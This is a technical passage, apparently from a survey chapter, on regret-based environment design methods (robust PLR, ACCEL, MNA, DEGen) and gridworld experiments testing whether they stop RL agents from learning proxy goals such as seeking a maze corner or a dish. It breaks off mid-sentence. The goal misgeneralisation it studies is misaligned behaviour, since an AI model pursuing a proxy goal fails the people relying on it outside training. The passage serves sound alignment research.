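Prioritised level replay (PLR) doesn't train a generator. It draws levels at random and keeps those with the highest scores in a store of fixed size, called a buffer. Jiang and colleagues developed a robust version, which starts with an untrained policy, an empty buffer and a program that draws random levels. In each round, the algorithm chooses at random between two actions:

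- **Explore.** Draw new levels, run the current policy in them without updating it, and estimate its regret. Store the levels with the highest estimates, discarding lower-scoring ones if the buffer is full.
- **Replay.** Pick levels from the buffer, favouring those with high scores and those that the agent hasn't played for a while. Run the policy in them, update it, and score the levels again.

The original method also updated the policy on newly drawn random levels. Jiang and colleagues give a theoretical reason for leaving out those updates. Suppose a share q of training is on random levels and the rest is on levels that maximise regret. They prove that, at an equilibrium, the agent's largest regret is within 2q(B⁺ − B⁻) of the lowest achievable, where B⁺ and B⁻ are the upper and lower limits on returns. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and half the training is on random levels, this margin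 is 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. Leaving out the updates on random levels makes q zero, which removes the margin.

A mouse that sees the whole maze shouldn't need this precaution at an exact equilibrium, because it can behave differently in each maze. The precaution matters more for agents that can't tell which level they are in, and so may have to do worse in one level to do well in another.

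Robust PLR can find only levels that its random draws produce. If α is 0.001 and the algorithm draws 256 mazes at a time, a distinguishing maze appears about once every four batches. The algorithm can then replay that maze many times, so distinguishing mazes can make up much more than 0.1% of training.

### ACCEL: editing the stored levels

Random draws become less useful as levels get larger, because interesting arrangements make up a smaller share of the possibilities. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) addresses this with ACCEL (Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels), which adds an editing step to robust PLR. After the policy trains on a stored level, ACCEL makes a few random edits to the level, such as adding or removing a wall or moving the goal. It then runs the policy in the edited level without training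 on it, estimates the regret, and stores the level if the estimate is high enough.

The ACCEL maze experiments began with empty rooms, which edits gradually turned into complicated mazes. In tests on mazes of 51 by 51 squares, far larger than those in training, ACCEL agents succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 25% for robust PLR. The successful agents roughly followed the rule of keeping to the left-hand wall.

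ACCEL relies on the assumption that small edits usually change regret only a little. This is true of some edits for a corner-seeking mouse. Moving the cheese from one interior square to the next usually leaves regret at around 0.9, so edits can turn one distinguishing maze into hundreds. But moving the cheese out of the corner, to a square off the mouse's route, raises regret from 0 to about 0.9, and this jump can't be predicted from the mouse's regret in the original maze. Adding one wall can also seal off the cheese and bring regret back to 0. ACCEL should therefore be better at multiplying distinguishing levels than at finding the first one, which depends on a lucky random draw or edit.

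| Method | Source of new levels | What it can find | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | A trained generator | Any level the generator can build, if the antagonist outperforms the protagonist there | Levels where both agents make the same mistake |
| Robust PLR | Random draws | Any level that comes up in the draws | Levels that are too rare to come up |
| ACCEL | Random draws and edits | The same levels, and others within reach of repeated edits | Levels that neither the draws nor the edits reach |

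### Estimating regret

Even when a buffer method draws the right level, it will discard it if the score is too low. An algorithm can estimate the agent's own return by running it a few times, but regret also depends on the best possible return, which is harder to find. In their small environments, Abdel Sadek and colleagues could calculate it with a graph algorithm, which gave them the oracle-latest estimator:

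oracle-latest = V⋆(θ) − V̂_latest(π; θ)

where V̂_latest(π; θ) is the average return of the current policy in its latest episodes in level θ. Most environments have no such oracle. The max-latest estimator uses the highest return that any episode in that level has earned so far in training, V̂_max(θ):

max-latest = V̂_max(θ) − V̂_latest(π; θ)

In the earlier maze, where the cheese is ten steps away, the best possible return is 0.991, and an agent that reaches the cheese on step 30 gets 0.971.

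| The mouse's record in this maze | Highest return so far | Latest average | Oracle-latest | Max-latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has always gone to the corner | 0 | 0 | 0.991 | 0 |
| Reaches the cheese on step 30 in one episode out of ten | 0.971 | 0.097 | 0.894 | 0.874 |
| Reaches the cheese on step 30 every time | 0.971 | 0.971 | 0.020 | 0 |
| Once reached the cheese on step 30, but now always goes to the corner | 0.971 | 0 | 0.991 | 0.971 |

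In the first row, the mouse has never reached the cheese, so its highest return and its latest average are both 0. Max-latest gives the maze the same score as it would if walls sealed off the cheese, so the score gives the adversary no basis for keeping the maze. After a single accidental success, the highest return rises to 0.971, and the score stays high until the mouse succeeds regularly.

Max-latest can therefore pick out distinguishing mazes early in training, when the mouse wanders and sometimes bumps into the cheese. Once the mouse heads firmly for the corner, it is unlikely to reach the cheese in a newly drawn distinguishing maze. Max-latest will then probably miss that maze, because there is no earlier success on record.

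### Estimates that rely on the critic

Other estimators use the critic, the part of the agent that predicts future return. Jiang and colleagues proposed two. Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) is

MaxMC = (1/T) Σₜ (R_max − V̂(sₜ))

Here T is the number of steps in the episode, R_max is the highest return so far in that level, and V̂(sₜ) is the critic's predicted return in situation sₜ. The formula resembles max-latest, with predictions in place of measured returns. If the critic's predictions are too high, MaxMC is too low.

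Positive value loss (PVL) doesn't need a record of past returns. At each step, it compares what happened with what the critic predicted:

δₜ = rₜ + γV̂(sₜ₊₁) − V̂(sₜ)

This is positive if the reward and the next prediction together exceed the previous prediction. The algorithm then adds up these surprises from step t to the end of the episode, giving less weight to later ones:

Aₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

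The number λ lies between 0 and 1 and has nothing to do with the learning coefficient of the same name. Positive value loss is the average of these sums, after replacing the negative ones with 0:

PVL = (1/T) Σₜ max(Aₜ, 0)

The score is therefore high when the agent does better than the critic predicted. This can identify levels where the agent is improving, but it is an odd measure of regret. If a mouse goes to the corner and its critic correctly predicts that it will earn nothing, the PVL is 0 in every distinguishing maze.

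### How well the common estimates worked

In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested the estimates that UED methods were then using. Their main environment was JaxNav, a simulation in which a robot must reach a target without hitting obstacles. Using an agent trained with PLR and MaxMC, they collected 2,500 levels on which the agent's success rates were spread evenly from 0 to 1. They then ran the agent on these levels again and compared each level's scores with the agent's success rate on it.

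MaxMC rose slightly with success rate, when it should have fallen, because regret in a solvable level that ends in either success or failure is roughly the failure rate. PVL was a little better at finding levels that the agent solved only sometimes, but it was so noisy that it also gave high scores to many levels that the agent had already mastered. The researchers suspected that the critic was the cause, since the robot sees little of its surroundings, which makes its return hard to predict.

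Scoring levels by the agent's failure rate, 1 − p, where p is its success rate, produced some of the most robust agents in the single-robot JaxNav task when only solvable levels were used. On those levels, the failure rate is close to true regret, so the problem in JaxNav seems to have been the regret estimates, not regret as an objective. The same score did badly when unsolvable levels were included, because every unsolvable level has a failure rate of 1, the highest possible score.

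Their own solution was to stop estimating regret and to score levels by learnability:

learnability = p(1 − p)

A level's learnability is p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on that level. It is highest, at 0.25, when the agent succeeds half the time, and 0 when the agent always succeeds or always fails. One can read p as the chance that the agent has a success to learn from, and 1 − p as how much it could still improve. One algorithm regularly runs the agent in thousands of random levels and keeps those with the highest learnability. It then trains the agent on a mixture of these levels and random ones. In experiments, this method generally produced more robust agents than PLR and ACCEL.

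Learnability has the same weakness as max-latest when an agent has firmly learned the wrong goal. If the mouse never gets cheese outside the corner, p is 0 in the distinguishing mazes, so the score is also 0. In the last row of the table, where the mouse has stopped going to the cheese, learnability is also 0, while max-latest is 0.971. Learnability is also defined only for deterministic tasks that end in success or failure.

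The finding about MaxMC and PVL doesn't apply directly to Abdel Sadek and colleagues' mouse experiments, because the mouse sees the whole maze and max-latest measures the mouse's current return instead of relying on the critic. But max-latest still depends on the mouse having done well in the level at some point.

### Maximised negative advantage

*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score called maximised negative advantage (MNA), which is high when the agent does worse than it could have expected at some point along its route. The derivation starts from an idealised case, with a deterministic environment and a critic V whose predictions are exact.

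1. Run the agent once in the level. For each number of steps j, calculate

   Wⱼ = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γʲ⁻¹rⱼ + γʲV(sⱼ₊₁)

   This is the expected return of an agent that repeats the first j moves of the run and then follows its usual policy. W₀ is simply V(s₁), the current policy's expected return from the start.
2. The best possible policy does at least as well as any of these alternatives, so V⋆(θ) is at least as large as the largest Wⱼ.
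3. Subtracting the current policy's expected return gives a lower bound on regret:

   G(π; θ) ≥ maxⱼ Wⱼ − W₀
4. A real critic makes mistakes, and one overestimate anywhere on the route could inflate the maximum. Mead and colleagues therefore look only n steps ahead. They also replace W₀ with Wₙ, which depends less on the critic's first guess and more on what happened next. The score becomes

   max(W₀, W₁, …, Wₙ) − Wₙ
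5. They calculate this from every step of the run, not just the first, and for every n. They average over n with weights (1 − λ)λⁿ, and then over all the steps.

After the fourth step, the score is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound. It is an estimate whose accuracy depends on the critic.

Suppose a mouse walks past the cheese on its way to the corner, and the critic's predictions along the way are 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 (beside the cheese), 0.4 and 0 (in the corner). With a four-step lookahead from the start and no discounting, the score is 0.8 − 0 = 0.8. With λ = 1, PVL would be 0 because the mouse never did better than the critic predicted.

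This works only if the critic assigns a high value to reaching the cheese. If it assigned a high value to reaching the corner instead, as the CoinRun critic did with the end of the level, its predictions would not drop when the agent walked past the cheese, and the maze might get a low score.

An unsolvable maze causes the opposite error. The critic may predict success because it doesn't detect that the cheese is out of reach, and the mouse then fails, so the score is high. Mead and colleagues set the score to 0 for any level that the agent has never solved. This stops the adversary from filling training with impossible levels, but it also discards solvable levels where the agent has always failed. The maze in the first row of the table would get an MNA of 0, and its max-latest is also 0.

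### Building the level as the agent explores

Mead and colleagues also changed how a generator learns. A generator like PAIRED's places dozens of objects before the agent moves and then receives one score for the whole level. This single score makes it hard to learn which objects mattered, especially if the agent never saw some of them.

Dynamic environment generation (DEGen) starts with an empty level. The agent sees only a 5-by-5 square in front of it. Before each of the agent's moves, the generator decides whether each square that has just come into view will be a wall, an empty square, the goal or some other object, so it wastes no effort on squares that the agent never sees. The generator's reward for each placement is the part of the regret estimate that comes from the agent's steps before the next placement, which gives the generator frequent feedback.

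The researchers tested the method in mazes like those used for PAIRED, and in a harder version with a key and a locked door. In the harder version, most random mazes can be solved without the key, but every test maze requires it. The table gives the percentage of trials in which agents solved eight hand-designed test mazes, averaged over eight training runs.

| Training mazes | DEGen with MNA | PLR with MNA | ACCEL with MNA | PLR with MaxMC | Domain randomisation |
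|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 13 × 13 | 96 | 92 | 91 | 83 | 76 |
| Key and door, 13 × 13 | 93 | 84 | 90 | 29 | 52 |
| Key and door, 17 × 17 | 78 | 77 | 57 | not reported | not reported |
| Key and door, 21 × 21 | 80 | 43 | 31 | not reported | not reported |

In the 13-by-13 mazes with keys, the new score raised PLR's success rate from 29% to 84%. With PVL, PLR's success rate was only 3%, far below that of domain randomisation. A poor estimate can therefore be worse than none, because it directs training towards the wrong levels.

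DEGen's own advantage is clearest in the largest mazes, where randomly generated levels rarely require the key. At 17 by 17, it performed about as well as PLR. DEGen took about 26 hours to train in the standard mazes, compared with seven for PLR and six for ACCEL. The comparison gave every method the same number of policy updates, so it doesn't show which would do best with equal computing time.

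In a version of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes into place, however, ACCEL with MaxMC gave the best results, ahead of MNA. Most random Sokoban levels are impossible, and many of the rest are probably hard. Mead and colleagues suggest that a score designed to pick out hard levels is less useful there.

These experiments tested whether agents could solve unfamiliar mazes, not whether they had learned the right goal. DEGen would also be of little help when the mouse sees the whole maze, because the generator would have to fill in every square before the mouse's first move.

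### Why training may not reach an equilibrium

Jiang and colleagues prove that robust PLR produces a minimax regret policy if training reaches a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. They do not prove that training will reach one, even with perfect regret estimates. Parker-Holder and colleagues note that ACCEL inherits the same conditional guarantee.

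PAIRED also requires that the generator and the antagonist can't gain by changing their strategies together. Suppose both mice always go to the corner and the generator always puts the cheese there. If only the generator changes, by moving the cheese, both mice miss it and the estimated regret stays at 0. If only the antagonist changes, by learning to look for the cheese, it still ends up in the corner. No player gains by changing alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium in which the protagonist has the wrong goal. The generator and the antagonist could raise the estimated regret to almost 1 if the generator moved the cheese and the antagonist learned to follow it, but they would have to change together. Without the extra condition, Dennis and colleagues prove only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist in every level, which is true here because both mice go to the corner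 even when the cheese is elsewhere.

Training may also never settle, like the mouse and adversary described earlier that keep switching between corners. Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, explain why the usual theory does little to rule this out. The analysis of PAIRED treats the game as a table of payoffs with one row for each possible policy, but in practice training makes small changes to the weights of neural networks. Regret can have several separate low points as the agent's weights vary, and several separate high points as the generator's vary, and no general result guarantees that training will reach an equilibrium under these conditions.

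### A method with a proof of convergence

Monette and colleagues make the adversary's side of the problem simpler. They replace the generator with a list of probabilities y₁, …, y_N, one for each level in a fixed set of N levels. The agent, with weights x, and the adversary then play

min_x max_y [ Σᵢ yᵢG(πₓ; θᵢ) + cH(y) ]

The first term is the agent's average regret over the adversary's choice of levels. H(y) is the entropy of the list, which is highest when all levels are equally likely, and the positive number c sets its weight. With the entropy term, the adversary has exactly one best response to any policy, and its objective has no other local maxima.

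The drawback is that the adversary no longer concentrates entirely on the worst level. Apart from a small minimum probability that the proof requires, its best response gives each level a probability proportional to exp(G/c). Suppose the mouse has a regret of 0.9 in one level out of 4,000 and 0 in the others. If c is 0.1, the adversary picks that level 67% of the time. If c is 0.2, the adversary picks that level only about 2% of the time, still 88 times as often as a uniform draw would.

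In each round, the algorithm scores the current policy in every level. It then makes a small change to the agent's weights to reduce the objective and a much larger change to the adversary's probabilities to increase it. Because the adversary learns faster, it stays close to its best response while the agent slowly improves.

Monette and colleagues prove that, within a limited number of rounds, training visits at least one policy that is nearly stationary. At that policy, the slope of the objective, with the adversary responding as well as it can, is smaller than a chosen threshold κ, so small changes to the agent's weights hardly reduce the objective. The bound on the number of rounds grows roughly as 1/κ⁴ when κ is small, so halving κ can multiply the bound by 16. The proof covers regret and negative return as scores, because in both cases the agent's gain is the adversary's loss, but it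 doesn't cover learnability.

A nearly stationary policy can still have high regret, so this result doesn't guarantee the small ε that Theorem 2 requires. Suppose a mouse heads for the corner so reliably that each of the ten moves towards the cheese has only a 1% chance. Its chance of taking all ten is 10⁻²⁰, and doubling the chance of every move raises this to only about 10⁻¹⁷. The slope is practically zero, so the policy is nearly stationary, but the mouse's regret is about 0.99.

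The theorem also requires a fixed set of levels. If α is 0.00001, a random set of 4,000 levels has a 4% chance of containing any distinguishing levels. To calculate regret, the algorithm in the proof also needs the best possible return in each level.

In practice, Monette and colleagues usually relax these requirements. They often replace low-scoring levels with new ones, and they train the agent with PPO, which the proof doesn't cover. In a standard set of mazes where they could calculate regret exactly, the version of their method that scored levels by regret did much better than earlier methods on each agent's worst solvable levels. In XLand-Minigrid, a harder set of gridworld tasks, they couldn't use exact regret, and their method beat earlier ones only when it scored levels by learnability, for which they have no convergence proof.

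## Tests of minimax regret training in gridworlds

None of the algorithms that search for high-regret levels is guaranteed to reach the small ε in Theorem 2, so experiments are needed to test whether they prevent goal misgeneralisation in practice. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared domain randomisation with robust PLR and ACCEL on three maze tasks. They made distinguishing levels progressively rarer in training to see when each method started producing agents with the wrong goal.

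### Three tasks

Cheese in the corner is the task from the theorems. All three tasks use mazes of the same size, with a limit of 128 steps and a 25% chance that each square is a wall.

In the "cheese on a dish" environment, the proxy goal is to reach an object, the dish, instead of a place. The cheese usually lies on the dish, which can be anywhere in the maze. In distinguishing levels, the cheese and the dish are in different places. The episode ends when the mouse reaches either one, so a mouse that runs to the dish doesn't get the cheese.

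The network receives each maze as a stack of grids of ones and zeros, called channels. The walls, the mouse and the cheese have one channel each, but the dish has six identical channels. The researchers added the copies to encourage the network to follow the dish. Without them, only the reward would distinguish the dish from the cheese.

Keys and chests is a version of Barnett's game. Each key opens one chest, for a reward of 1. Levels have either three keys and ten chests or ten keys and three chests, so the mouse can never open more than three chests. The proxy goal is to value keys for their own sake.

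| Task | Usual training level | Distinguishing level | Training steps | Runs per setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese in the top-left corner | Cheese anywhere | 200 million | 8 |
| Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish apart | 200 million | 3 |
| Keys and chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | 400 million | 5 |

The division is only approximate for keys and chests. Picking up two keys before the first chest can be the fastest plan. In some levels with ten keys, all the keys lie on the way to the chests, so a mouse that values keys loses nothing by collecting them.

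### Training and scoring

For each task, Abdel Sadek and colleagues wrote one random generator for the usual levels and another for distinguishing levels. Training drew from the second generator with probability α, which ranged from 0.00001 to 0.1. They also ran baselines with α at 0 and 1. The true share of distinguishing levels was slightly below α, because the second generator sometimes sealed off the cheese or put it in the corner.

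Every agent used the same kind of convolutional network and trained with PPO. Each agent played 256 mazes in parallel for 128 steps between updates, so 200 million steps took about 6,100 rounds. Domain randomisation drew 256 new mazes each round, about 1.6 million in all. With α = 0.00001, only about 16 of them would have been distinguishing.

Robust PLR and ACCEL each kept a buffer of 4,096 levels. Each ran separately with max-latest regret estimates, which rely on the highest return so far in a level, and with exact oracle-latest estimates, making four regret-based methods. ACCEL made 12 random changes to each level it edited. In the two cheese tasks, a change could add or remove a wall or move the mouse's starting square, but not move the cheese or the dish. In the keys and chests task, a change could also move a key or a chest, but not alter the number of either.

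The researchers then measured each trained agent's average return over 512 steps in each of 256 distinguishing levels. Some of these levels were impossible, so even a perfect agent's average return would have been lower than the return available in a typical solvable maze. The scores of agents trained with α = 1 are a better guide to the highest realistic score.

### Results

In "cheese in the corner" and "keys and chests", domain randomisation led to goal misgeneralisation until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of training. In "cheese on a dish", about 1% was enough. Langosco and colleagues had earlier seen a large improvement at 2% in CoinRun, so the necessary share varies a good deal between tasks.

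These failures show that Theorem 1 describes a real problem. In the "cheese in the corner" gridworld with α at 1%, 200 million steps of ordinary training did not correct a loss of at most 0.01 in average return.

The regret-based methods usually did better than domain randomisation at the same α, though ACCEL with max-latest estimates did worse in keys and chests. In cheese in the corner, all four regret-based methods avoided goal misgeneralisation at an α of 1%, and some did so when distinguishing levels were even rarer. ACCEL with exact regret succeeded in all three tasks at every positive α tested, down to one level in 100,000. Robust PLR with max-latest estimates was the least robust of the four overall.

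Theorem 2 does not require a minimum α, but most of the regret-based methods failed once α was low enough. Their adversaries could only use distinguishing levels that had already been drawn at random. Robust PLR could replay such a level many times. ACCEL could also make altered copies of it, which probably explains why ACCEL with exact regret performed best at low α.

ACCEL's success at the lowest α also depended on the network generalising from a few cheese positions to many others, which Theorem 2 neither assumes nor explains. ACCEL drew new levels about as often as domain randomisation did, so it too would have found about 16 distinguishing mazes in 200 million steps. Since its edits never moved the cheese, the mouse could have practised with the cheese in only about 16 places outside the corner. Yet the mouse did well in tests where the cheese could be anywhere.

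### How often the adversary chose distinguishing levels

The theory predicts that an adversary facing a corner-seeking mouse will choose distinguishing levels. To test this, Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured the share of the adversary's training levels that were distinguishing, averaged over the whole run, and compared it with α. Under domain randomisation, this share equals α apart from chance variation.

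In every task, the regret-based adversaries chose distinguishing levels more often than those levels' base rate, except when they used max-latest estimates in keys and chests. The share of distinguishing levels among those they chose fell as α fell, and so did the agents' scores. This is good evidence that the methods work as intended, by giving agents more distinguishing levels, and not just by choosing mazes with more complicated walls, for example. In cheese in the corner, domain randomisation succeeds when distinguishing levels make up about 10% of training levels, so an adversary that raises their share that far should succeed too.

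The share of distinguishing mazes can change during training, which a single average doesn't show. Once the mouse goes to the cheese wherever it is, these mazes have no more regret than others, so the adversary gains no regret by favouring them. A successful adversary may therefore have used a much higher share early in training than its average.

### Were the failing agents still skilful?

A low score on distinguishing levels could also come from poor navigation, so the researchers tested the agents on non-distinguishing levels too. In both cheese tasks, every method earned a high return on these levels at every α. The same was true of keys and chests, except at α = 1, where agents trained only on distinguishing levels. Those agents did badly on levels with few keys and many chests, evidently because they had never seen such levels in training.

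The researchers also scored the agents on the proxy goal in distinguishing levels. In the cheese tasks, agents that did badly on the intended goal tended to do well on the proxy goal. They could still navigate the maze, but they went to the wrong place. The evidence is especially clear for the dish, because the mouse can't reach both the cheese and the dish in one episode when they are apart.

A proxy score was harder to define for keys and chests, so the researchers measured the average number of keys the mouse carried. At most three keys are useful in a level with three chests, so a mouse carrying more has probably collected keys for their own sake. But a mouse that picks up keys along the way and then can't find the chests would also carry too many, so the evidence for goal misgeneralisation is weaker in this task.

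### Why ACCEL failed with keys and chests

Max-latest estimates of regret are too low in levels where the mouse has never done well, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues think this caused the failure. When chests are scarce, the mouse is unlikely to open several by chance, so its highest recorded return stays far below the best possible return.

Suppose a level has ten keys and three chests, and the best plan opens the chests on steps 20, 40 and 60, for a return of 2.89. A mouse that collects all ten keys first and opens the chests on steps 100, 112 and 124 still gets 2.68, because the discount is mild. But if it opens one chest on step 100 and then runs out of time, it gets only 0.91. The table compares a level where this always happens with a three-key level where the mouse usually does well. The numbers are invented for illustration.

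| Level | Best possible return | Highest so far | Latest average | Exact regret | Max-latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 keys, 3 chests | 2.89 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 1.98 | 0 |
| 3 keys, 10 chests | 2.89 | 2.80 | 2.40 | 0.49 | 0.40 |

An adversary using exact regret would choose the first level, where the mouse has the most to learn, but one using max-latest would choose the second. Domain randomisation doesn't select levels by regret, so it at least trains on distinguishing levels at their base rate.

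This error affected ACCEL more than it affected robust PLR, apparently because ACCEL was more flexible. If ACCEL's buffer fills with three-key levels, its edits produce more of them, and some of these get high scores in turn. The same flexibility helped ACCEL when it used exact regret.

Max-latest worked better in "cheese in the corner", where one accidental success is enough to correct the estimate. To correct it in "keys and chests", the mouse would have to find three chests and a key for each before time runs out.

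Poor estimates had a similar effect on robust PLR in Mead and colleagues' key-and-door mazes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest estimating the best return with a second agent, as PAIRED does, or from the critic's predictions, although either estimate could reflect the same proxy goal that the mouse learned.

### Changing what the edits can do

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also ran ACCEL with three other kinds of edits, which could change whether a level was distinguishing. For cheese in the corner, the edits worked as follows.

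| Kind of edit | How it treats the cheese | Is the edited maze distinguishing? |
|---|---|---|
| Preserving (main runs) | Leaves it where it is | Only if the original was |
| Resampling | Always puts it in a random place with probability α, otherwise in the corner | With probability of about α |
| Mixed | Gives each of the 12 changes a 1-in-12 chance of resampling it | As with preserving edits 35% of the time, otherwise as with resampling |
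| Unrestricted | Always puts it in a random place | Nearly always |

Resampling edits gave worse results than preserving edits, and mixed edits fell in between. This would be expected if ACCEL's advantage comes from copying rare distinguishing levels. When α is small, a resampling edit almost always puts the cheese back in the corner, so edited copies of a distinguishing maze are rarely distinguishing. In keys and chests, mixed edits with max-latest estimates did as badly as preserving edits.

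When edits were unrestricted, the adversary filled its buffer with distinguishing levels whichever estimator it used, even when the underlying distribution contained none (α = 0). ACCEL could then prevent goal misgeneralisation.

That is weaker evidence for regret than it may seem, because the edits alone put the cheese outside the corner in nearly every edited maze. Domain randomisation would probably have succeeded too if it had used mazes generated in the same way, since in the main runs it needed the cheese to be outside the corner in only about 10% of mazes. The experiment does show that an adversary's freedom to change levels matters at least as much as how it scores them. A designer who hasn't noticed that the cheese is always in the corner could still let the adversary move every object in the maze, including the cheese.

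### Longer training

Longer training should help domain randomisation if its only problem is seeing too few distinguishing levels. In the runs of 1,500 million steps described earlier, longer training did help when α was 0.001. At lower values of α, most regret-based methods did better after 200 million steps than domain randomisation did after 1,500 million.

The number of distinguishing mazes can't explain this difference. With α at 0.0001, domain randomisation would have drawn about 1,200 of them in the longer run, while robust PLR would have drawn about 300 in the shorter run and ACCEL about 150. But under domain randomisation, each distinguishing maze came with about 10,000 others in which going to the dish was correct. The regret-based methods could train repeatedly on the few they had, so those mazes could make up a much larger share of training.

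### Cheese near the corner

In another set of runs, the second generator placed the cheese only within a square region around the top-left corner. The researchers varied the size of the region, with α between 0.0003 and 0.01, and tested the agents with the cheese anywhere in the maze.

Domain randomisation scored low at every region size, but this adds little new information because it also failed at these values of α when the cheese could be anywhere. The regret-based methods, all using max-latest estimates, chose the restricted distinguishing levels more often than those levels' base rate, and in some cases avoided goal misgeneralisation.

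A mouse that sits in the corner gets no reward even if the cheese is two squares away, so nearby cheese can produce as much regret as distant cheese. The adversary can therefore detect the failure without access to mazes where the cheese is on the far side. But Theorem 2 does not imply that the mouse will then go to the cheese in those mazes, because the adversary could not use them. The mouse has to generalise to them. For most values of α, the researchers ran only one agent per setting, so the mixed results may be partly due to chance.

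### A more visible dish

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested how the prominence of a proxy affects learning by varying the number of identical channels showing the dish from 1 to 24. With one channel, all the methods, including domain randomisation, showed some resistance to goal misgeneralisation even when α was small. Extra channels made domain randomisation much more likely to produce dish-seeking mice.

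The extra channels contain no new information, but they probably make the dish easier to learn about. Each channel has its own weights in the network's first layer. When the agent is rewarded for going to the dish, the weights for all the copies can grow together, so the network's response to the dish can grow faster than its response to the cheese.

The number of channels had little effect on the regret-based methods. The adversary's share of distinguishing levels and the agents' scores both stayed almost constant. Regret depends on the mouse's behaviour rather than on which features are easiest for its network to learn.

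In cheese on a dish, domain randomisation needed about 1% of levels to be distinguishing when the dish had six channels. With fewer channels, it would probably have needed a smaller share. The thresholds therefore depend on choices that the researchers made partly to provoke the failure, so they can't serve as estimates for other tasks.

### Blind spots

An average over 256 levels can hide a serious failure in a few of them. To check for this, the researchers took the first of the eight agents trained with each combination of method and α in the cheese-in-the-corner environment. They tested it in 122 mazes with the same walls and starting square but a different cheese position in each.

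Better adversaries and higher values of α generally produced agents that reached the cheese in more places. But some agents that did well elsewhere still had blind spots, or positions where they failed to get the cheese. If an agent missed the cheese in only one of the 122 mazes, its average return would fall by less than 0.01, while its largest regret could be close to 1.

The agents with blind spots were therefore still far from minimax regret, which depends on the worst level. Their high scores show that goal misgeneralisation became less common, but not that the guarantee in Theorem 2 applied to them. All the mazes in this test had the same walls, so an agent without blind spots on these mazes could still have some on others.

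### How fair the comparison was

Abdel Sadek and colleagues gave every method the same number of steps for policy updates, but the regret-based methods used additional steps to evaluate levels. For every round of training, robust PLR used an average of two rounds to evaluate new levels, while ACCEL used one for new levels and one for edited ones. Both therefore used about three times as many total steps as domain randomisation. Runs with the regret-based methods took about 80 minutes instead of 40 in one of the cheese tasks, and about 110 minutes instead of 60 in the task with keys and chests.

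The runs of 1,500 million steps show that the extra steps can't explain all of the advantage in cheese on a dish. The other two tasks have no such check, and domain randomisation might have succeeded in them at a somewhat lower α than 10% with twice the training time.

The best results also relied on exact regret, which required a separate solver for each task. For the cheese tasks, the solver only had to find the shortest path to the cheese, avoiding the dish when the two were apart. Keys and chests required more work:

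1. Find the shortest distance between every pair of relevant squares, which are the mouse's starting square and the positions of the keys and chests.
2. List the orders in which the mouse could collect three keys and open three chests. There are 720 ways to choose three of the ten more plentiful objects in order, and 6 ways to order the three scarce ones. There are also 5 ways to alternate between keys and chests so that the mouse always has a key when it reaches a chest. That makes 720 × 6 × 5 = 21,600 sequences.
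3. For each sequence, add up the distances to get the steps s₁, s₂ and s₃ on which the chests open, and calculate the return as γ^(s₁−1) + γ^(s₂−1) + γ^(s₃−1), leaving out any chest that would open after step 128.
4. Take the highest return.

This is fast for three chests, but a level with ten keys and ten chests would have about 2 × 10¹⁷ sequences. Outside small gridworlds, designers usually have no such solver, and if they could calculate the best behaviour in every level, they might not need reinforcement learning. The researchers included exact regret to simulate better estimators than those available. The exact-regret results indicate what ACCEL might achieve in future, while the max-latest results are closer to what a designer could expect now.

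ACCEL's results also depended on the choice of edits. Edits that never change whether a level is distinguishing prevented ACCEL from finding new distinguishing levels, but they also protected the ones it had already found. Designing these edits required knowing which features separated the two goals, so someone who had not noticed the proxy could not do it deliberately. They might choose something closer to the mixed edits, which worked less well, or the unrestricted ones, which worked better.

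Some settings also had few runs. The results for cheese on a dish come from three runs per setting, whereas Ramanauskas and Şimşek needed hundreds of agents to see how much preferences varied with the random seed. The broad differences between methods appear in several tasks and are probably reliable, but the value of α at which each method starts to fail is much less certain.

### Replications and extensions

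As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of the regret-based runs. The closest follow-up is the open-grid experiment by Elliott and colleagues, one of whom also co-authored the original study. They trained 14 or 15 agents in each of 12 settings. They used the same network design as the original study but a simpler learning algorithm, REINFORCE, and no adversary.

Many of those agents went through a corner-seeking stage, which supports the finding that training for average return can favour the corner. It also suggests that the 10% threshold depends partly on when training stops. But the experiment provides no evidence about whether minimax regret training helps.

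Repeating the original study would not take an especially large amount of computing. Each run used a single A100 graphics processor, and all the experiments together, including those with maximin, took about 3,900 processor-hours. One of the researchers has released a code library, *jaxgmg*, containing all three tasks. On a laptop, it can simulate about 3.2 million steps per second of the cheese in the corner task when the mouse moves at random.

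However, the library's documentation describes it as unfinished. So far, it supports PPO training only in the cheese in the corner task, and the documentation lists no regret-based methods. The library also contains tasks that Abdel Sadek and colleagues did not study, including a simplified version of Shah and colleagues' task with the misleading partner.

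## When the agent cannot see everything about its situation

Theorem 2 relies on one policy having zero regret in every level, which is possible only if the mouse sees the whole maze. Many agents see only part of their surroundings. A robot's camera doesn't show what is behind a closed door, and a driver often can't see ice. If two levels look the same but require opposite actions, the agent has to act the same way in both, so it will have some regret in at least one.

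Missing information does no harm if it would not change the best action. *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability* (2026) shows that regret can fall to zero exactly when the same action is best whatever the hidden facts are. For example, a mouse choosing between two doors needs to know which one hides the cheese, but not what kind of cheese it is.

### Regret that no policy can remove

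Suppose some levels show the mouse two closed doors, with cheese behind one of them. Opening the door with the cheese earns 1, opening the other earns 0, and either choice ends the episode. If we ignore discounting, a mouse that opens the left door with probability p has a regret of 1 − p when the cheese is on the left and p when it is on the right. These add up to 1, so the larger is at least 0.5, and the mouse minimises it by choosing each door with equal probability.

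Abdel Sadek and colleagues model limited sight by shrinking the set of policies. The smaller set, Φ, contains only policies that act alike in situations that look alike. Regret in a level becomes

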